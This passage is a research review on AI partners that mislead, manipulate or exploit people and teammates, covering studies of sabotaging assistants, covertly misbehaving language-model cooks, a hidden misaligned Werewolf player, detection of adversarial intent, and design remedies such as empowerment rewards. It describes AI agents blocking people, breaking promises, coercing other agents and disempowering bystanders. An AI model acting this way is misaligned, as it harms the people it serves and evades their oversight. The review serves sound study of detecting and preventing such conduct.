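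The comparison also doesn't show how much of the harm came from modelling trust, because an assistant that simply became less accurate after ten rounds would also have lowered the score. The neural-network assistant did significantly more damage than the other one ($p<.05$), which suggests that the quality of the model mattered, but each group had only 12 or 13 teams. A third group with an assistant that gave as many wrong answers, but at random times, would be a clearer test.

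People grew suspicious of the neural-network assistant and gave its answers fewer points as the 15 rounds went on ($p<.001$ for the trend). But Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the distrust came too late, after most of the harm was done. Teams also failed to learn which of their human members was the most reliable.

Language models were no more resistant when given the same task. The researchers replayed the games to several models, showing them the chat and everyone's past record, and asked them to divide the points. They warned the models that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose, but the attack still lowered every model's score significantly.

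### Bad apples among language-model cooks

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) studied teams of four Overcooked cooks, all controlled by GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI language model. No humans played, but two paid annotators labelled the cooks' chat messages afterwards.

Two cooks fetched ingredients, one sliced them and carried them to the pots, and one cooked and served the soup. Each game lasted three minutes, and the cooks could chat while they worked. In most games, the cook who fetched tomatoes had secret instructions to misbehave in one of three ways and followed them in roughly 30% of the relevant steps.

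| Hidden behaviour | Average step at which teammates first raised a problem | Games in which someone directed a correction at this cook | Games in which one such message also described the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises one job and does another | 47 | 90% | 61% |
| Does its own job and takes over other cooks' jobs | 42 | 88% | 54% |
| Leaves ingredients on out-of-the-way tables | 77 | 97% | 31% |

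The high figures in the third column do not mean that teams recognised a bad member. A program prompted the cooks to speak when it detected trouble, such as an idle pot, and their instructions told them to address a specific teammate by name. A request like "bring the tomatoes to the board" therefore counts, even if the speaker suspects nothing. Heo and colleagues don't report how often teams corrected the same cook when it was behaving well, which readers would need to know to interpret the figures.

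The misbehaving cook could not change its behavior, so a team could recover only by working around it. This was easiest when the cook broke its promises, because anyone could compare its words with its actions. In almost half of the correction messages in those games, the speaker took over the job or changed their own plan. When ingredients ended up on distant tables, teams often repeated the same request without adding new information, and their output hardly recovered. Teammates could see that the tomatoes were missing, but the move that caused the shortage had happened several steps earlier.

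The study measures how extra suspicion affects team performance but gives no rate of false accusations. In half of the games, the other cooks had stronger instructions that required them to name the person responsible, describe the problem and give an order when progress was poor. Under these instructions, fully cooperative teams served far fewer soups. In the chat logs, cooks blamed teammates for ordinary delays, and every such message interrupted both the speaker and the person addressed.

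| Team's hidden problem | Soups, weaker instructions | Soups, stronger instructions | Soups, weaker instructions (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Broken promises | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Taking over jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Misplaced ingredients | 2.7 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

The last column gives the averages over all three kitchens from the paper's appendix, which differ from those in the main comparison. The difference affects the claim that stronger instructions help against the hardest problem, because the resulting 4.8 soups is well above the 2.7 in the main comparison but almost the same as the 4.7 in the appendix. The evidence of harm to cooperative teams is more secure, since 5.0 is well below both 8.0 and 7.4.

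Teammates may also blame the wrong cook, according to a small pilot with five games per kitchen for each combination. They took 138 steps to name the slicer when it was misplacing items and 118 to name the server, compared with 72 and 77 for the cooks who fetched ingredients. The researchers suggest that teams at first blamed the cooks who supplied the ingredients.

### What a teammate can observe

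The three studies gave teammates very different evidence about the bad member.

| Study | Movement | Messages | Past reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliveira and colleagues | Visible, along with both scores | None from the selfish bot | One round of 60 seconds |
| Musaffar and colleagues | None | The assistant's answers and the students' chat | Right or wrong, revealed after every round |
| Heo and colleagues | Logs of every cook's recent actions | Shared chat | Only what the logs and chat revealed |

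The trivia players had the clearest evidence, because they learned after each round whether the assistant had been right, but they still adjusted too slowly. Ordinary Overcooked doesn't show players whether the agent could have stepped aside or carried more onions.

Messages can help players identify a harmful partner if they can be checked against actions, as with the cook that broke its promises. When players have only words to go on, a harmful partner may be much harder to find. In *Even More Deception* (2026), language models played Werewolf, a game of discussion and bluffing, with a secretly misaligned player among them. When asked directly whether there was such a player, the others answered "no" more than 90% of the time.

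In the standard kitchen, people can judge a partner only by its movements. An agent that leaves its partner extra work most resembles the cook that misplaced ingredients, since each move can look reasonable and the harm appears later, somewhere else. The language-model cooks took longest to raise that problem, even with written logs of everyone's actions. People may be better or worse at noticing it, but none of the three studies tested this.

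Noticing exploitation from movement probably requires a record of many encounters. In *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) had language models watch the trivia games for signs of a hostile assistant. The best models judged about 82% of ten-round stretches correctly, but when judging one round at a time without extra training, all of them classified every round as harmless.

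A simple calculation shows why one encounter reveals so little. Suppose one agent in ten is exploitative and refuses to give way in 80% of corridor meetings, while an ordinary agent refuses in 50%. After $n$ refusals in a row, the probability that the agent is exploitative is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8^n}{0.1 \times 0.8^n + 0.9 \times 0.5^n}$$

One refusal to step aside raises the probability that the agent is selfish from 10% to only 15%. Five refusals raise it to 54%, but by then the person has given way five times. If the agent steps aside at the next meeting, the probability falls to 32%, so an agent that is occasionally considerate can avoid suspicion for much longer.

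## When influence counts as manipulation, and what could prevent it

The designers of the selfish and harmful partners knew what those partners would do. Manipulation is harder to identify when an agent's designers only trained it to score points. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied such unintended manipulation in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They found that existing definitions draw on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They did not settle on a single definition, partly because philosophers still disagree about what manipulation between people is.

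### Four questions and how to answer them

An agent has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers can look for these incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows lead from the agent's decisions to the things they affect, and on to its reward. If a path from a decision to the reward runs through the person's behaviour, the agent has an incentive to control that behaviour. In the onion-blocking game, one such path leads from where the agent stands, through the ingredient the person picks up, to the tomato bonus. Even without such an incentive, a system can copy manipulative habits from recordings of people.

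An agent may have an incentive to manipulate people but never act on it, for example because it had too little data to discover the tactic. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat intent as a separate question. They count behaviour as intentional if it is part of a deliberate, systematic pattern rather than chance, and they stress that this does not credit the system with a mind. One test they describe is to change how the world responds to the system's actions and see whether the system adapts. For the onion blocker, researchers could train a second agent on recordings of people who never turn away from a blocked path. If the second agent did not block the onions, the first agent's blocking must have depended on its effect on people. Researchers could also check whether the first agent's Q-function assigns blocking a higher value than cooking only when the person seems to be heading for the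 onions.

Asking people whether they were aware of the influence can be unreliable, because they may misunderstand how the system works, and a leading question such as "did the agent steer you?" may prompt them to say "yes". A less direct measure is how well people understand the system, for instance whether they can predict what it will do. Researchers could pause the game and ask where the agent will go next, and why. They need to ask why because someone might correctly predict that the agent will stand beside the onions without knowing that it is pursuing a tomato bonus. Carroll and colleagues leave open which kind of ignorance makes influence covert.

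Under one definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Choosing what to compare the outcome with is difficult. People change their habits and beliefs all the time, so a difference between before and after does not show harm. In a cooking study, the natural comparison is a game with an agent that cooks equally well but does not use the tactic. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as "better off", and they could not do so from the score alone.

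### Persuasion and coercion

Carroll and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A person is persuaded if they are aware of the influence and meaningfully agree to it, and coerced if they are aware of it but do not agree. Manipulation requires the person to be at least partly unaware of the influence, which takes away their chance to agree or resist.

They also cite a narrower definition of coercion, which is to reduce a person's acceptable choices to one. The person can still judge the options, and rationally takes the only acceptable one left. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents influencing one another, sets up this kind of coercion by letting one agent file reports against another. Enough reports trigger a formal review of the second agent's role. The second agent receives an alert each time a report is filed, so a threat to file another is credible.

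A cook in the standard kitchen can influence its human partner only by changing what is within the partner's reach or in their way. It cannot threaten or argue, so the difference between these forms of influence depends on how the partner interprets its movements.

### Four cases from the kitchen

| Question | Passing a plate | Blocking the onions | Refusing to give way | Spoiling tomato soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
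| Does training reward it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if training partners step aside | No |
| Does the agent pursue it systematically? | Probably | Probably | Described, not counted | It recurs, but not as a way to influence anyone |
| Is the person unaware? | Of the bonus, not the plate | Of the bonus, and perhaps of the purpose | No | No |
| Does it harm the person? | No sign of it | Depends on what they value | Extra walking, never measured | Yes |

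The agent nudged the person by passing them a plate. The person did not know about the bonus for their deliveries, but they could see the plate and were free to leave it there. Hong and colleagues reported nothing to suggest that serving the soup left anyone worse off, so on the evidence so far, this was covert influence without known harm. The same tactic could become exploitation if the agent left one person to make every delivery and they resented it.

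Blocking the onions is the hardest case. There is some evidence that the tactic worked by changing what people did. In Hong and colleagues' study, the best agent outscored the others when paired with people, but all the agents scored about the same with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. But blocking could have affected people in different ways. If someone thinks the agent is just clumsy and ends up worse off by fetching tomatoes instead, the agent has manipulated them. Someone who realises that the agent will not let them through and gives up unwillingly has been coerced. The study measured scores and did not report what people thought the agent was doing, so it cannot distinguish manipulation from coercion.

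Refusing to give way is easier to classify, because nothing about it is hidden. The 2019 agent trained with a model that imitated human play kept to the shortest path while carrying a dish. People could see that they had to move, so this was not manipulation. It was mildly coercive if the person had no other way through, and exploitative if they minded the extra walking more than they valued the extra points. The self-play agents that could go only one way around Coordination Ring were merely rigid, since they probably never had a reason to learn to make a partner yield.

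The agent that spoiled tomato soup gained nothing by doing so and had never learned to help. This was a failure of competence, so measures against manipulation would not fix it.

### Influence as help

Hong and colleagues trained their agents to influence people because bias or a lack of information often makes people play badly. An agent that knows more could coach them. In one example, a person chops tomatoes because the tomatoes are close by, although a robot could make the salad and is bad at plating the main course. Putting a plate beside the person gets both jobs done faster. Emma Brunskill, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Science News that such methods could help people who don't know how best to reach their goals, for instance by sending better-chosen reminders to exercise.

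Avoiding influence altogether would also rule out useful systems. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of maths exercises. The software has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it ignored that incentive. A student can ask for this kind of influence.

The cooking experiment makes a weaker case for influence than it may seem to. The researchers had withheld information about the tomato bonus that they could have given participants in one sentence. A coach normally tells people what they are working towards, but these participants could not agree to the aim or reject it because they didn't know what it was. The agent also took away an option when it stood in front of the onions. Micah Carroll remarked that blocking could be a form of coercion, as part of a broader point that even a well-meaning AI may help in ways people dislike.

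In their ethical statement, Hong and colleagues call influence over human behaviour a "double-edged sword", because an agent that misunderstands what people value will steer them towards the wrong thing. Their example is recommender systems, which they blame for wasted time and polarisation. Brunskill goes further, worrying that a system that recommends products can try to sell us more today and also shape us into people who buy more.

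### When a higher score leaves the person worse off

Suppose a tomato soup scores 40 points and an onion soup 20. If the agent does nothing, the person makes onion soup. The agent can make the person use tomatoes by blocking the onions, but it loses 5 points' worth of cooking time. Using tomatoes also makes the person worse off by the equivalent of $c$ points, which the score leaves out. They might have to walk further or might dislike tomatoes.

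The agent blocks because $40 - 5 = 35$ is more than 20. It would do so whatever $c$ is, because $c$ isn't part of its reward. A person who cares about the team's points gets $35 - c$ instead of 20, so they are worse off when $c$ is greater than 15. Blocking raises the score by 15 in either case, but a person with $c = 10$ gains 5 from being blocked and a person with $c = 25$ loses 10.

In a real game, the person may not respond, and the change may last for more than one soup. Let $b$ be the cost of blocking, $p$ the chance that it works, $g$ the extra points per soup, and $n$ the number of soups for which the person keeps using tomatoes. The agent's expected gain is $pgn - b$. The person's gain is the same amount minus $pcn$. Training therefore favours blocking that harms the person when

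$$0 < pgn - b < pcn$$

This can happen only if the reward leaves out something the person values. If the reward included $c$, the agent would block only when blocking helped. The person also has to respond to being blocked. With $g = 20$, $b = 5$ and a single soup, blocking raises the agent's expected reward only if it works more than a quarter of the time. The agent has no reason to block a partner that always fetches onions, like Hong and colleagues' script.

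Finally, the benefit has to last long enough to outweigh the points lost in securing it. Suppose the agent loses 50 points by repeatedly blocking a stubborn person until they switch for good, then gains 20 points per soup. An agent that looks only one soup ahead would expect a net loss of 30 points. The tactic yields a net gain from the third soup on, or from the fourth if the agent discounts later rewards with $\gamma = 0.99$ and the team delivers a soup every 25 steps. With three soups and no discount, the agent gains only 10 points and the person loses if $c$ is more than about 3.3, so a tactic that barely benefits the agent can harm even people with quite small objections.

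Carroll and colleagues make the same point about recommender systems. No single recommendation can make someone addicted, but a system that plans over many steps could gradually lead a person to addiction. They note that several large platforms seem to be considering training for long-term measures, partly to reduce clickbait. They warn that this could create an incentive for slower manipulation that is harder to detect.

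The inequality describes what training rewards. We cannot use it to predict whether a particular agent will find the tactic, and it does not cover accidents such as the spoiled tomato soup.

### Removing or hiding the incentive

Designers can prevent influence by limiting the agent's actions so that it cannot affect the person, or discourage it by subtracting a penalty for influence from the agent's reward. Sheng and Paleja did the opposite and rewarded cooks for making a teammate's useful response more likely, which can include getting a teammate to switch roles. Turning their bonus into a penalty could discourage influence.

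In the soup example, a penalty of more than 15 points stops the agent from blocking, even when $c$ is zero and the person would have gained 15 points. A general penalty on influence would also discourage plate-passing, and possibly moving in a way that a partner can easily follow. Almost any agent that works near people will influence them, so the penalty has to apply only to the kinds of influence that matter.

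Designers can also try to remove the incentive by training the agent as if its actions had no effect on certain aspects of the person. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call these aspects "delicate state", meaning parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to specify what we want, such as a person's political beliefs. Their method divides the world into a robust part $s$ and a delicate part $z$, and is meant to leave the agent with no incentive to control $z$.

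In the kitchen, $z$ could be the person's plan. During training, the agent would calculate its reward as if the person would keep wanting onions no matter what the agent did. Blocking would then appear to earn $20 - 5 = 15$ points, less than the 20 for staying out of the way. Passing a plate could still be worthwhile, because it works even if the person's habits stay fixed.

But the result depends on what the designer includes in $z$. If people usually fetch tomatoes whenever the onions are out of reach, a designer might treat this as a fixed habit and leave it out, and the incentive to block would return. Even an agent with no incentive to change a person's plan may change it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues' argument that such an agent is safe relies on the delicate state being stable, so that unplanned effects do little damage.

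### Uncertainty about what the person wants

Hong and colleagues end their ethical statement by calling for agents with "proper uncertainty". For the soup agent, this would mean including $c$ in its objective and treating its value as uncertain. Suppose $c$ is 5 for 60% of people and 25 for the rest. The average is 13, so blocking raises a person's expected value by $15 - 13 = 2$ points. An agent that maximises expected value will therefore block everyone, and the 40% of people for whom $c$ is 25 will lose 10 points each.

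Uncertainty helps more if the agent can reduce it. If the agent could ask each person about tomatoes, losing 1 point each time, it would block only the people who gain 10 points from being blocked, for an average of $0.6 \times 10 - 1 = 5$. Asking scores higher than guessing here, and it also gives people a chance to object.

When the agent cannot ask people what they want, it has to infer this from their actions, which can go badly wrong. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) simulated a person surrounded by four heavy blocks on a grid. An assistant could move the blocks but had to work out the person's destination from their movements. When the assistant considered two possible destinations, one of them correct, the person always reached the right one. The success rate fell to 50% when the assistant considered every square a possible destination, and to 55% when it considered only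 two, both wrong.

In the failed runs, the assistant had put a block on the true destination. The person waited beside it, so the assistant learned nothing more. An assistant that blocks the onions could create the same kind of false evidence, because once people give up on the onions, their behaviour looks like a preference for tomatoes.

### Letting people say what they accept

Micah Carroll wants people to be able to tell a system which kinds of influence they are comfortable with. He told Science News that someone might let an AI argue for a strategy but not force them to follow it. He thinks researchers have yet to build this in.

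The closest test in the cooking game is McDonald and Gonzalez's agent with adjustable settings, though the settings covered kitchen jobs, not blocking. The results suggest that showing people an agent's settings is not enough. People found the agent significantly more enjoyable and effective than one with hidden settings when they could choose the settings themselves, but not when they could only see them.

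Designers could add a control for standing in someone's way. If the person chose "discourage", the agent would lose points each time it blocked their path. But a control covers only the tactics its designer thought of. An agent penalized for standing in front of the onions could instead carry them off and leave them in a corner.

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people broader questions about how they want to be influenced. A social network could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and take the answer into account. It could also ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. But a company may have a financial reason to ignore the answers, and some requests may be wrong to grant. Approval after the fact is weak evidence if the influence changed what the person approves of.

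### Rewarding the person's ability to act

Du and colleagues tried to avoid guessing what people want by rewarding an assistant for increasing a person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much the person's actions can change what happens next. When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different future states the person can reach. A cook who can fetch an onion, a tomato or a plate, or stay put, can reach four states, so the cook's empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the assistant blocks the onions, three states remain, and empowerment falls to about 1.58 bits.

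The assistant's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + w\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the person's empowerment and $w$ is its weight. In the soup example, blocking gains 15 points and costs the person about 0.42 bits, so a weight above roughly 36 points per bit would prevent it. Like a penalty on influence, this also stops blocking that would have helped. Unlike that penalty, it leaves the agent free to put a plate within reach, because the person loses no options.

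On the grid, an assistant that maximised empowerment always got the person out from among the four blocks, but it took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 for goal inference with a short, correct list of possible goals. Du and colleagues then tested an approximation that needs less computation with 20 people in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft. The player shared control with a computer copilot. People landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17% with an ordinary one ($p<.0001$).

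The empowerment copilot mostly helped by keeping the craft slow and stable. People rated their control higher with it (4.7 out of 7, against 3.6), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The reward favored hovering because a craft in the air can still go almost anywhere, but the player was trying to land.

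Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, brought the idea to Overcooked. They maximised what they call effective empowerment:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s^+$ is a state some random number of steps in the future, and $I$ is the mutual information between that state and the person's current action $a_t^H$. $I$ is high when knowing the person's action makes the future state much easier to predict. The method estimates $I$ by comparing two learned predictions of the future state, one that uses the person's action and one that ignores it. Sheng and Paleja's influence bonus uses a similar comparison to measure the agent's effect on its teammates, whereas Myers and colleagues reward the agent for the person's effect on the future state.

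They tested the agent with a cloned human, and no real person played.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new agent scored highest in every kitchen, but the random assistant came second or close to it, so the gain from deliberate help was modest. One game from Coordination Ring shows the agent following the clone's choice instead of steering it. The agent waited for the clone to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full. Filling that pot would probably have produced a soup sooner.

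Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward for the person. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, and that the person can reach every state and tends to choose better actions more often. The reward is averaged over possible goals, so a person with one particular goal may still do badly.

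Their measure can also miss blocking, because mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty in the person's action. If someone always walks to the onions from a certain spot, their action there carries no information, so blocking them at that spot does not lower the agent's score on this term. Du and colleagues' definition avoids the problem because it covers everything the person could do, including things they never choose.

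Having more options is not always better for a person. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant should not try to prevent that choice. Myers and colleagues also warn that changing a sign in the objective would produce an agent that takes people's options away, and that designers have to decide whose empowerment counts.

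### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to a bystander when an assistant serves only one user. They placed all three on a small grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached, and the assistant could move the boxes. If $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, the assistant disempowers the bystander when

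$$J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A) > 0$$

where $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is one that acts at random. The researchers trained assistants with two objectives, on 100 generated layouts for each set of abilities. The figures are the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
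|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Neither objective included the bystander, but the results differed widely when the assistant could do more. An assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its estimate of the user's future assumed that the bystander would move randomly.

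In other layouts, the assistant pushed a box towards the bystander's goal, could not pull it back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Sometimes it did nothing. One bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user.

In that last case, leaving the box alone counts as disempowerment only because the comparison is with a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box by luck. Compared with an assistant that never moves, the bystander would have lost nothing. The reported rates therefore mix harm with a failure to help. The bystanders were also programs that followed planned routes and did not learn to avoid the assistant, whereas people might.

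Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant equally for the user's empowerment and the bystander's. They tested this on 110 layouts. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a far higher share than in the main experiment, so these layouts may have been unusually prone to the problem. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly lowered the user's reward. How much weight each person should get is not obvious, and with more bystanders, the assistant would have to know what every one of them can do.
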